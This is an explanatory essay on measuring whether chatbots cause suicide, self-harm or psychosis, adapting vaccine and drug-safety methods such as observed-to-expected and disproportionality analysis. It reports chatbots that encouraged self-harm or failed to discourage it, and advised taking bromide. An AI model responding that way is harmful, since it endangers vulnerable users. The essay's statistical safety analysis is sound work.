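In 2006, four people in Israel died within 24 hours of an influenza vaccination, and the vaccination campaign stopped for a time. All four were at high risk of sudden death because of their age and existing illnesses. Later analyses found that more than 1 in 1,000 such patients die every week, so chance alone might have produced about 20 deaths in the day after vaccination. Black, Eskola and colleagues (2009) use the episode in *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety* to argue that, before a campaign begins, health officials should know how many coincidences to expect.

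Among 100 million chatbot users, some will attempt suicide hours after a conversation that had no effect on them. Observed-to-expected analysis compares the number of reported cases with the number expected from such coincidences.

### The calculation

The analyst chooses an outcome, a population, a time window after the exposure and a base rate, then multiplies:

expected cases = people exposed × base rate × length of window

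Black and colleagues apply this to Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. In British data, about 1.87 people per 100,000 develop it each year. If 10 million people receive a vaccine that has no effect on the disorder, the number who develop it within a week should be about

10,000,000 × (1.87 / 100,000) × (7 / 365) ≈ 3.6

Suppose that doctors report ten cases. Rare events that occur independently of one another follow the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k cases when the expected number is E:

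P(k) = e^(−E) × E^k / k!

The probabilities of 0 to 9 cases add up to 99.6%, so chance would produce ten or more only about 0.4% of the time. It would produce seven or more about 7% of the time, which is too often for seven cases to be convincing. The ratio of observed to expected cases is 10 / 3.58, or 2.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 5.1. *Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination*, a German study, treated the number of reports as significantly higher than expected if the lower end of this interval was above 1. Ten cases would meet that standard, and regulators would then investigate further.

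The calculation so far assumes that every case gets reported. Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025), in *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, describe how makers of COVID-19 vaccines repeated their calculations assuming people had reported only half or a quarter of cases. With a quarter reported, coincidence should produce about 0.9 reports instead of 3.6, and four reports would be enough to be suspicious, instead of eight.

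The Poisson formula also requires a count of separate events. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search an incident database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. It counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 figure came from only 12 database entries, some describing individual cases and others safety tests or large groups of users. A Poisson test of the total is meaningless when one entry can add thousands of cases.

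### Background rates for the 2009 influenza vaccine

Black and colleagues published background rates of disease in October 2009, as many countries were beginning mass vaccination against pandemic H1N1 influenza. Guillain–Barré syndrome was an obvious worry because cases had risen after the American swine influenza vaccinations of 1976–77. The researchers gathered rates for this and other conditions from published studies and hospital databases, and calculated how many cases to expect by coincidence within a day, a week and six weeks of vaccination.

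Among 10 million vaccinated people, 21.5 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome and 5.75 sudden deaths would be expected by coincidence within six weeks. Among 1 million vaccinated pregnant women, 397 miscarriages would be expected within a day, though this estimate is probably too high because women don't get vaccinated evenly throughout pregnancy. If the United States vaccinated 100 million people, more than 200 would develop Guillain–Barré syndrome within six weeks by coincidence.

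The vaccine did carry a small risk. An analysis of American data, described in CME30's *Meta-analysis finds small excess risk of paralysis disorder*, found about 1.6 extra cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome per million people vaccinated, or 16 per 10 million, compared with roughly 21.5 coincidental cases per 10 million. Anyone who had dismissed every report as a coincidence would have missed the extra cases. Deeks, Lim and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario*, estimated how many background cases to expect in the province and how many more there would be if the vaccine did cause the disorder. A chatbot company could make similar estimates before it releases a product.

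### Sixty harm reports among 100 million users

WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, and that for each adult who died, more than 20 others may have attempted suicide. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives an age-adjusted global suicide rate of 8.9 per 100,000. These are still the latest global figures, since WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) lists the 2023 estimates as forthcoming.

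If the invented chatbot had no effect on anyone, and its 100 million users were at average risk, a year would bring about

suicides: 100,000,000 × (8.9 / 100,000) = 8,900

attempts: 8,900 × 20 = 178,000

The 60 harm reports amount to about one for every 3,000 of the 178,000 expected suicide attempts. The expected figure includes every attempt, while the reports cover only those that somebody blamed on the chatbot and reported. The low ratio therefore doesn't mean that the chatbot prevents nearly all suicide attempts among its users.

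All 60 reports could be coincidences if one in 3,000 of the people who attempted suicide, or their relatives, wrongly blamed the chatbot. But the company would also receive about 60 reports if the chatbot caused 1,780 extra attempts, a rise of 1%, and people reported 3.4% of them. The reports therefore neither establish an effect nor rule one out. The plausible number of extra attempts runs from zero to thousands, and Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

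Even a complete count of attempts might not show whether the number differs from what coincidence would produce, because the base rate is too uncertain. The global suicide rate fell from 9.0 per 100,000 in 2019 to 8.9 in 2021, and that small change lowers the expected number of attempts by 2,000. WHO also relies on modelling for 97 of 183 countries, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides. If there were 25 attempts per death instead of 20, the expected number would rise by 44,500.

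The harm definition for the invented chatbot covers only suicide attempts within 24 hours of a conversation, but this limit excludes nothing for people who use the chatbot every day. If everyone used it one day a week, about 25,000 of the 178,000 attempts would fall inside the window by coincidence. If the window covered only the 24 hours after a person's first conversation, it would contain about 490 attempts and 24 suicides by coincidence. Sixty harm reports from that first day would be much harder to dismiss as coincidence, because one in eight of the coincidental attempts would have had to lead someone to blame the chatbot and report it.

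Coincidence can also produce rescue reports. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (cited by Varadarajan and colleagues). At that rate, the invented chatbot would have 150,000 such users a week. All its users together would be expected to make about 3,400 suicide attempts a week. Even if the 150,000 made all of those attempts, about 98% of them would not attempt suicide that week, and any of these people might sincerely credit the chatbot. Very few would need to do so to produce 400 rescue reports in a year.

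### Age, sex and country

The expected number depends a lot on who the users are. Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) reports that WHO's lowest regional suicide rate is 4.0 per 100,000, in the Eastern Mediterranean. The US rate in 2022 was 14.2. Age also matters. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and very few of them die by suicide, so dividing the 727,000 deaths among everyone else gives a rate of about 12.

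| If all 100 million users were | Suicides per 100,000 a year | Expected in a year | Expected in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the world | 8.9 | 8,900 | 24 |
| Aged 15 or over | about 12 | 12,000 | 33 |
| Women | 5.6 | 5,600 | 15 |
| Men | 12.3 | 12,300 | 34 |
| In the Eastern Mediterranean | 4.0 | 4,000 | 11 |
| In the United States | 14.2 | 14,200 | 39 |

Users differ in age, sex and country, so an analyst should calculate the expected number for each combination and add them up. The base rate must also be recent. American suicide rates rose 37% between 2000 and 2018, so someone who applied the 2000 rate to a product's users in 2018 would have found a large excess of suicides even if the product was harmless.

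Looking at each group separately can also reveal an effect that is too small to detect in the total. Serradell and colleagues describe this happening with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. Early analyses found no excess. Israel's health ministry then noticed cases in young men, and separate calculations by age and sex confirmed an excess in younger people, particularly males, after the second dose. A chatbot that doubled the risk of suicide for 1% of its users, and no one else, would likewise raise the total number of suicides among its users by only about 1%.

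### Sam Altman's estimate

In September 2025, Sam Altman made a calculation of this kind in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), he said that 15,000 people a week die by suicide and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT. He concluded that, "assuming this is right", about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still kill themselves:

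15,000 × 0.10 = 1,500

Both inputs are roughly right. WHO's figure of 727,000 suicides a year is about 14,000 a week. The Daily Aus reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population. If those users die by suicide at the global rate, about 1,400 of them do so each week.

This calculation gives an expected number of suicides, but there is no observed number to compare it with. At the average suicide rate, about 1,400 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each week even if ChatGPT had never influenced anyone. The figure would be similar for any product used by a tenth of the world's population.

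Altman added that these people "probably talked about it", but the arithmetic doesn't support this, because it treats someone who asked ChatGPT only for recipes the same as someone who described a suicide plan. Some news reports still made the conversations part of the estimate. Fortune (2025) described roughly 1,500 people with suicidal thoughts who may have spoken to ChatGPT, and ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* described people who may be discussing suicide with it before they die.

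The estimate also can't show whether ChatGPT saves lives. In the same interview, Altman said he hears "all day" about lives ChatGPT has saved. He calculated his figure for deaths from a base rate but got his impression of rescues from testimony, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. To learn whether ChatGPT's users die more or less often than expected, researchers would have to match death records to user accounts and find a base rate for similar people.

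### Why people who seek out chatbots differ

Such a base rate is hard to find because distress can lead people both to use a chatbot and to attempt suicide. Epidemiologists call this confounding, where a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome, so the two occur together even if neither causes the other.

Varadarajan and colleagues found that respondents often turned to AI to avoid burdening others, and point to a theory of suicide in which believing that others would be better off without you contributes to suicidal desire. Reluctance to bother a friend is much milder than that belief, but the two may often go together. If so, some of the people most likely to choose a chatbot over a friend are already at higher risk.

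A small group of such users can change the expected number considerably. Suppose that 1 million of the invented chatbot's users came to it in a crisis and have 20 times the average risk of suicide, while the other 99 million have the average risk:

99,000,000 × (8.9 / 100,000) + 1,000,000 × (178 / 100,000) ≈ 10,600

That is 19% more than the 8,900 expected at average risk, even with no effect from the chatbot. A Poisson test would give a probability of practically zero for an excess this large. But the test only allows for random variation around the base rate, and here the base rate is too low. It could instead be too high if many people use a chatbot mainly for work and are healthier than average.

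Adjusting for age and sex removes only part of the problem. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested such comparisons on vaccines. Without adjustment, they missed fewer than 10% of real effects, but in some scenarios they raised a false alarm every time there was no effect. Adjusting for age and sex, and measuring the background rate around a visit to a doctor, lowered the false alarm rate to about 50%. For chatbots, the background rate might be measured around a first call to a crisis line or a first online search about suicide, so that users are compared with other people who were looking for help.

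Under-reporting has the opposite effect because it lowers the observed count. A ratio near 1 can therefore result from two large errors that cancel out.

### Psychosis

Reports of psychosis are harder to match to a base rate. Suppose that 25 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, which is a plausible figure for the general population. Then 25,000 of the invented chatbot's users would do so each year, or about 480 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. But that rate covers diagnosed disorders, while many reports about chatbots describe delusions that no doctor has assessed.

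Vaccine makers faced a similar mismatch. Serradell and colleagues describe a regulator that asked a company to include sepsis in its search for a rare inflammatory syndrome, which made the resulting ratios uninterpretable. The syndrome affects about 0.5 to 2 children per 100,000 a year after a COVID-19 infection, while sepsis affects 300 to 600 adults per 100,000.

Relapses also need a separate base rate, because a person who has had one psychotic episode is far more likely to have another than someone in the general population is to have a first. Counting relapses against the rate for first episodes would exaggerate how far the reports exceed the number expected by coincidence. Morrin and colleagues found earlier psychosis in 5.9% of cases in the Human Line accounts.

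An investigator who tries to avoid these problems by counting only delusions about the chatbot itself, such as a belief that it is conscious and has chosen the user for a mission, has no base rate to compare with. People who have never used a chatbot can hardly have delusions about their own conversations with one, but they may have similar delusions about God or television. A chatbot could therefore change what a delusion is about without making anyone ill who would otherwise have been well.

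### Where the method works

Observed-to-expected analysis works best when the outcome is rare, is easy to recognise, and should appear soon after an exposure with a known date. Even a few extra cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome can stand out a week after a vaccine dose. Suicide attempts among people who use a chatbot most days are far more common than Guillain–Barré syndrome, and there is no single date of exposure from which to start counting.

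The method also has a mixed record at finding problems that nobody has noticed. At the request of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), makers of COVID-19 vaccines used it to search for new safety signals. In early 2021, some companies' monthly reports contained about 300 estimates, which at a 5% threshold would produce about 15 false alarms even if every base rate were correct. Serradell and colleagues report that none of the new safety concerns was first detected this way, and that the signals EMA identified in 2021 came from individual reports. They worked for the companies that had to do the calculations, so they had an interest in being asked for fewer. But they also found the method useful for examining suspicions that had arisen elsewhere, as with myocarditis.

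Analysts who search for an excess in enough places will find one. Black and colleagues cite a calculation that 55% of California's census tracts would, by chance, have a statistically raised rate of at least one type of cancer. A company that compared every mental health outcome in every country each week would also find many excesses by chance, so it should choose the outcome and the time period before looking at the reports.

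Bromide poisoning would suit this comparison better than suicide, because it is rare and easy to confirm, and chat logs can show when a chatbot advised taking bromide. If a dozen users of one chatbot were poisoned within a few months of such advice, even a rough base rate would make coincidence implausible.

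## Comparing reports across products, versions and periods

Drug regulators, like analysts of chatbots, often lack a reliable base rate for a side effect, so they compare reports about one drug with reports about others, a method called disproportionality analysis. If 3% of the reports about one sleeping pill mention hallucinations, but only 0.5% of the reports about all other medicines do, regulators have a reason to read the sleeping-pill reports closely. The method requires neither a base rate nor a count of users, which makes it attractive for chatbots, since companies seldom publish how many people use each version.

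### The two-by-two table

Suppose that the maker of the invented chatbot received 5,000 harm reports of every kind in the year, including the 60 that blame it for a suicide attempt. Half of those 60 concern one model, version B, although B accounts for only a fifth of all the harm reports:

| Invented example | Self-harm | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
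| All other versions | c = 30 | d = 3,970 | 4,000 |
| Total | 60 | 4,940 | 5,000 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe three common measures. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of B's reports that concern self-harm with the same share for the other versions:

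PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.03 / 0.0075 = 4.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares, and gives nearly the same answer when the event is a small part of all reports:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (30 × 3,970) / (970 × 30) ≈ 4.1

The information component (IC) starts from the number of self-harm reports B would have if self-harm made up the same share of every version's reports. Self-harm makes up 60 of the 5,000 reports, or 1.2%, so B's 1,000 reports should include 12:

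IC = log₂(observed / expected) = log₂(30 / 12) ≈ 1.3

An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many. Although B's PRR is 4, it has only 2.5 times the expected number of reports, because its own reports raise the 1.2% average.

Analysts usually set a threshold for each measure. For the PRR, a common rule requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) of at least 4. For the ROR, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above 1, with at least three reports. For the IC, the lower end of the interval must be above 0. Version B easily passes all three tests.

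Small numbers can produce spectacular ratios. If one of the other versions had only five harm reports, and one of them concerned self-harm, the expected number would be 0.06 and the ratio of observed to expected nearly 17. To keep such flukes off the list, analysts shrink the estimate, pulling it towards "no difference" more strongly when there are few reports. One method, which *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* applies to reports about eye drops, adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number:

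version with one self-harm report: (1 + 0.5) / (0.06 + 0.5) ≈ 2.7

version B: (30 + 0.5) / (12 + 0.5) ≈ 2.4

The ratio based on a single report falls from 17 to 2.7, while B's ratio hardly changes. The two versions differ more in their lower limits, which on the IC scale are about 0.7 for B and about −2.4 for the other version, far below the threshold.

### When publicity supplies half the reports

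Now suppose that a news story about suicide and version B prompted 15 of B's 30 self-harm reports, a case of stimulated reporting. Without them, B would have 15 self-harm reports among 985:

PRR = (15 / 985) / (30 / 4,000) ≈ 2.0

| Measure | Customary threshold | All 30 reports | Without the 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-square at least 4 | 4.0, chi-square 32 | 2.0, chi-square 4.4 |
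| ROR | Lower limit above 1 | 4.1, lower limit 2.5 | 2.0, lower limit 1.1 |
| IC, after shrinkage | Lower limit above 0 | 1.3, lower limit 0.7 | 0.7, lower limit −0.1 |

The PRR and the ROR still pass narrowly, but the IC fails. According to *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders*, shrunken measures are generally more conservative than unshrunken ones when data are sparse. The maker should therefore choose its measure and threshold before looking at the reports. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) advises that the threshold matters more than the choice of ratio. It recommends limiting false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, which could hide a reaction that raises the risk only modestly.

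Publicity about a product as a whole distorts the comparison less. If a story doubled every kind of report about version B, B would have 60 self-harm reports among 2,000, and the PRR would still be 4. But coverage of chatbots often concerns one outcome, such as a suicide that led to a lawsuit, and increases only the reports of that outcome.

In practice the maker could not tell which 15 people had written because of the story. But it could calculate the ratio month by month, as Cutroneo and colleagues suggest when publicity is a possible explanation. A ratio that was already high before the story would be hard to attribute to the publicity, so it would be much stronger evidence than one that jumped in the week of publication.

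### Why a ratio of 4 is not four times the risk

The table counts reports and doesn't show how many people used each version. Suppose version B had 50 million users and the other versions together had another 50 million. Each group would have produced 30 self-harm reports, or 0.6 per million users. The PRR would be 4 only because B's users complained less about everything else, which might mean B was the better product. If B had only 10 million users, the PRR would still be 4, but B's rate would be 3 self-harm reports per million users, nine times the rate for the other 90 million.

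The maker knows how many people used each version and should calculate these rates as well. Outsiders usually can't, and may want to rank products by their ratios instead. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against this even for drugs, because companies and patients don't report every drug equally often. So many published studies have drawn conclusions about risk or cause from such ratios that critics have named the habit "pharmacovigilance syndrome".

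Confounding affects these ratios too. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, so reports about diabetes drugs will mention pancreatitis unusually often even if the drugs are harmless. Version B could likewise attract lonelier users than the other versions. An analyst could allow for this by comparing B only with chatbots that attract similar people.

But a narrower comparison can hide a real effect. A cancer drug that damages the heart stands out against all medicines but may look ordinary among other cancer drugs, because many of them damage the heart too. Similarly, if every chatbot encouraged self-harm equally often, each would have a PRR of 1 compared with the others.

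Drug databases partly avoid this problem because they cover thousands of dissimilar products, most of them unrelated to any given side effect. They still contain no untreated people (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026, *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*), so reports about other drugs have to serve as a substitute. For the same reason, a database for AI would need reports about translation tools, search engines and image generators.

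### What AI reporting lacks

Disproportionality analysis depends on a shared database, and drug regulators are making theirs larger. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system to bring together its separate collections of adverse event reports on medicines, vaccines, medical devices, food, cosmetics and other products, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency* (2026).

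Reports about AI remain scattered among companies, support groups, forums and consumer agencies. The FTC's database had about 200 complaints about AI companies when FedScoop counted them, while Cutroneo and colleagues consider even a small database to have at least 500 reports. New laws will not create a large combined database soon. Mengesha and colleagues found that the European Union's AI Act sends reports of serious incidents to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of leading developers and cover catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI.

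The people who enter reports also have to use the same words for the same event. Drug regulators use a medical dictionary called MedDRA, which arranges standard terms in levels from broad to narrow. The European Medicines Agency calls such a scheme a precondition for automated screening. Its test for merging two terms is whether someone reporting a single patient, without a specialist's evaluation, could be expected to choose between them. By that test, "delusion" and "AI psychosis" should probably be one term in reports from relatives. If one company files suicidal thoughts under "self-harm" and another files them under "emotional distress", a comparison of their ratios will mostly reflect that difference in filing.

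Finally, each report needs a model version, which many users don't know. ChatGPT has sometimes switched models in the middle of a conversation, so even an attentive user could name the wrong one. Suppose staff at the invented company filed half of version B's reports of each kind under other versions. B would then have 15 self-harm reports among 500, the other versions would have 45 among 4,500, and the PRR would fall from 4 to 3. Random filing errors like these make versions look more alike than they are. The company could correct most of them from its logs.

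### Masking

A surge of reports about one problem can hide a signal about another. Suppose the maker removes a popular voice from version B, and 3,000 users write that losing it harmed them. B's 30 self-harm reports were 3% of 1,000 reports and are now 0.75% of 4,000, the same share as for the other versions. The PRR drops from 4 to 1, although nothing about self-harm has changed.

Reports about another product can also hide a signal. If a lawsuit over an older version added 270 self-harm reports about that version to the original table, the comparison group would have 300 self-harm reports among 4,270, or 7%, and version B's PRR would be 0.43. Someone who read this as a measure of risk would conclude that B protects people from self-harm. Cutroneo and colleagues warn against interpreting low ratios this way, because a low ratio may only show that people report one event less often than others.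 They recommend repeating the analysis without the reports suspected of masking the signal.

In *Assessing the extent and impact of the masking effect of disproportionality analyses* (2014), Maignen, Hauben and colleagues looked for masking among almost 50,000 pairs of drugs and events in two large databases. In the European database, another product masked about 60% of the pairs to some degree, but the effect was important in only 0.003% of them, mostly for rarely reported events. Removing the product with the strongest masking effect still revealed 974 more pairs that passed the threshold, including some true signals.

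Masking is probably a bigger problem for chatbots, because there are few products and ChatGPT has most of the users. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, methylphenidate similarly accounted for 51.3% of the reports in the comparison of ADHD drugs. To check for masking, the researchers compared each drug with all medicines given to children, and then with methylphenidate alone. The signals for the other drugs were 4.8 times as strong in the second comparison. An analyst of chatbot reports could likewise calculate each product's ratio with and without ChatGPT in the comparison group.

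The maker could build the same kind of table for rescue reports, using all favourable messages as the total. A version would deserve a closer look if users credited it with preventing suicide unusually often. But a campaign to keep that version would inflate its ratio, just as a lawsuit inflates the ratio for harm reports.

### Separating harm from exposure

Comparisons between years run into growth in the number of users. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately and then checking which grew faster. They begin with a question in a fixed form, which they call SORT after its four parts (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe):

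Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?

Their question about self-harm is how many conversations there are per calendar year in which an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system encourages such thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them. The risk event is the bad response, so the answer can't show how many people went on to hurt themselves.

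They found no direct count of such conversations, so they built an estimate for 2024 and 2025 in three steps:

1. They combined ChatGPT's weekly users, its share of web traffic to AI services and the share of its users in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that the same small percentage of users had a relevant conversation each week, on every chatbot and in both years.
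3. They multiplied the conversations by the share of undesirable responses in OpenAI's tests of its own models, which fell steeply from August 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of harmful conversations rose, but the share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell. This combination is "mitigating" in the framework. It would be "escalating" if the harmful share had risen along with exposure, "concentrating" if the share had risen while exposure fell, and "receding" if both had fallen.

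To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values from those ranges and classified each result. "Mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. These weights depend on the error factors, which the researchers set by rough judgement. The calculation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate was calculated from the exposure estimate. If the number of users is too high, both estimates will be too high, and the error will largely cancel out of the harmful share. The weights may therefore understate how strongly the assumptions support a fall in that share.

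The assumptions are a bigger worry, especially the assumption that OpenAI's rates apply to the whole market. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the estimate applied its rates to a growing number of people who used other chatbots. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, by May 2026.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If no chatbot had improved, 60% of the 12 million conversations in 2025, or 7.2 million, would have had a harmful response. The estimate of 4 million implies that better models prevented 3.2 million of these. If only ChatGPT improved, and it handled 60% of the conversations, about 1.9 million would have been prevented and 5.3 million would remain. Harmful conversations would have risen 2.2-fold instead of 1.7-fold, and the harmful share would have fallen to 44% instead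 of 33%. Much of the apparent progress would disappear, but the classification would still be "mitigating".

The threefold rise in exposure also comes entirely from growth in users, because the researchers held constant the percentage of users who have relevant conversations. They cite a survey in which twice as many American adults had used chatbots for health information in 2025 as in 2024. If people also became more willing to discuss suicide with a chatbot, both exposure and harm rose faster than the table shows.

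An average across all users could hide a worsening problem in a smaller group. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers. Character.AI, a companion service popular with them, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users between 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses of teenagers and companion services, which would require data the companies have not published.

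### News reports as a measure of harm

Researchers without company data often count incidents in public databases built from the news. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on articles sent in by volunteers, which human editors group into incidents. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects news automatically and uses language models to sort it. When Mengesha and colleagues examined them, the first had 1,460 incidents and the second 14,530 incidents and hazards.

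Much of that difference comes from how the databases work. The OECD monitor groups articles over four days, so a report of a death and an article about the resulting lawsuit months later can become two incidents. In the volunteer database, 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, so the count could change if a few of them became busier or lost interest.

For their question about self-harm, the researchers found 8 matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general articles about chatbots and suicide, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, involving four people. These numbers are too small to establish a trend.

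Both databases also miss most harms. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, record it and tell somebody, and then the database's maintainers have to find the story and accept it as relevant. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, only 1.6% would reach the database. The definitions exclude rescues, so neither database can be used to tell whether rescues are becoming more common.

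### Driverless cars as a test

Driverless cars offer a way to check counts based on the news, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and to declare the miles driven. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used this record to test a method adapted from the surveillance of infectious diseases. It makes up to three adjustments to the raw count:

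- **Delay.** Reports about driverless cars appeared on average 170 days after the incident, so recent months always look too quiet. If 60% of incidents normally reach the database within three months, 12 incidents recorded so far for a month that ended three months ago suggest a final total of 20.
- **Exposure.** The researchers divided incidents by miles driven in California. For deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people), which have no such record, they estimated exposure from the popularity of free software for making them.
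- **Media attention.** For deepfakes, they used the number of Google searches for the word to separate changes in risk from changes in interest. They made no such correction for cars, since they judged that bursts of coverage after a fatal crash were too brief to bias the count systematically.

The method then assigns each month to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phases are meant to help a government decide how to respond when it can't measure the risk exactly.

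The researchers applied the method separately to the AI Incident Database and to California's collision reports for January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, so one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the database's news-based counts by up to six months in either direction did not produce a significant correlation. The method assigned the same phase to both sources in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, for a kappa of only 0.062.

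One episode suggests why collision counts and incident counts based on news coverage differ. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her, and Cruise suspended its operations. With its cars off the road, its collisions fell to almost none, but the news-based count rose. The rise was small enough to be chance, but a count of news stories about a chatbot could rise in the same way just after its maker had withdrawn it.

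The two sources disagree partly because they cover different things. The news series included incidents outside California and cars that a human driver was supposed to supervise, while the state's record included many minor collisions that journalists would never cover. A fairer test would compare the same kinds of event in the same place. The low kappa shows that this news series was a poor substitute for the collision record, but it doesn't show how well a more carefully matched series would do.

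For deepfakes, the researchers had no independent record to check against, so they varied their model's settings and still found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022. This is weak reassurance, because their main conclusions about driverless cars also held when they changed the settings, even though the data series behind those conclusions hardly matched the collision record.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no such model can determine the phase by itself and that experts should judge it using both the model's output and their knowledge of the technology. To show how, they excluded the supervised cars and the incidents outside California, read the remaining reports and identified three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo's cars in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. A reader who knows that Cruise left the market, for example,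 will not mistake coverage of its departure for a sign of growing danger.

But the researchers did this reading themselves, after analysing the collision record, so they already knew when collisions had risen and fallen. No one has tested whether experts without that record would identify the same turning points. Experts on chatbots would have no such record, and would need the dates on which companies released or retired models, changed their memory features or faced new lawsuits. They should write down which of these events they expect to change the number of harms before they see any counts.

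## How often signals from drug users' reports proved right

Signals about chatbots are too recent for researchers to have tested many of them in controlled studies. Drug regulators have decades of signals that researchers later tested, sometimes in trials with thousands of participants. The record of those signals gives some idea of how far to trust alarming reports before such a study exists.

### Paroxetine

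On 13 October 2002, the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast "Secrets of Seroxat", about the antidepressant paroxetine, sold in Britain as Seroxat. About 4.4 million people watched it, and the programme received 1,374 emails. For *Paroxetine, Panorama and user reporting of ADRs*, Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues (2002) read all of them, along with 862 earlier messages from a web forum about stopping the drug. Excluding duplicates, 647 emails were negative about paroxetine, 234 were positive, and 469 contained little or no evidence that the writer had taken it. The researchers had competing interests, since the BBC employed two of them and paid the other two for the analysis, and Medawar had been in dispute with the drug regulator for years.

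Users' most distinctive complaint was "electric head", a sensation of shocks and whooshing that began when they missed doses or stopped taking paroxetine. Some doctors had told them their anxiety was coming back. Of the positive emails, 40% also reported significant withdrawal problems, and some of their writers credited the drug with saving their lives, so reports of withdrawal problems did not come only from people with a grudge against it.

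British regulators had held similar reports for about ten years. The regulator released summaries of its Yellow Cards, the forms on which health professionals report suspected reactions, to Medawar and Herxheimer for *A comparison of adverse drug reaction reports from professionals and users* (2003). In February 1993 its newsletter had mentioned 78 reports of withdrawal symptoms, including insomnia, tremor and confusion, but had not listed electric shocks. Of the first 78 summaries, five described electric shocks, three insomnia, three tremor and two confusion. According to Medawar and colleagues, staff had filed 52 reports of shock sensations under "paraesthesia", a medical term for tingling, and seven other entries for electric shock under "injury and poisoning", as if an electric current had injured the patients.

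In May 2003 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines set up an Expert Working Group to review paroxetine and related antidepressants, most of them selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs). The group reported in December 2004 that any SSRI could cause withdrawal reactions, that paroxetine seemed to cause them more often than most, and that some were severe and disabling. An earlier official analysis of Yellow Cards had called such symptoms rare and relatively mild. The group found no clear evidence that the drugs caused dependence by the formal diagnostic criteria. But Pharmafile's *GSK to remove Seroxat ‘not addictive’ claim* reports that paroxetine's manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), decided to remove the words "These tablets are not addictive" from its patient leaflet.

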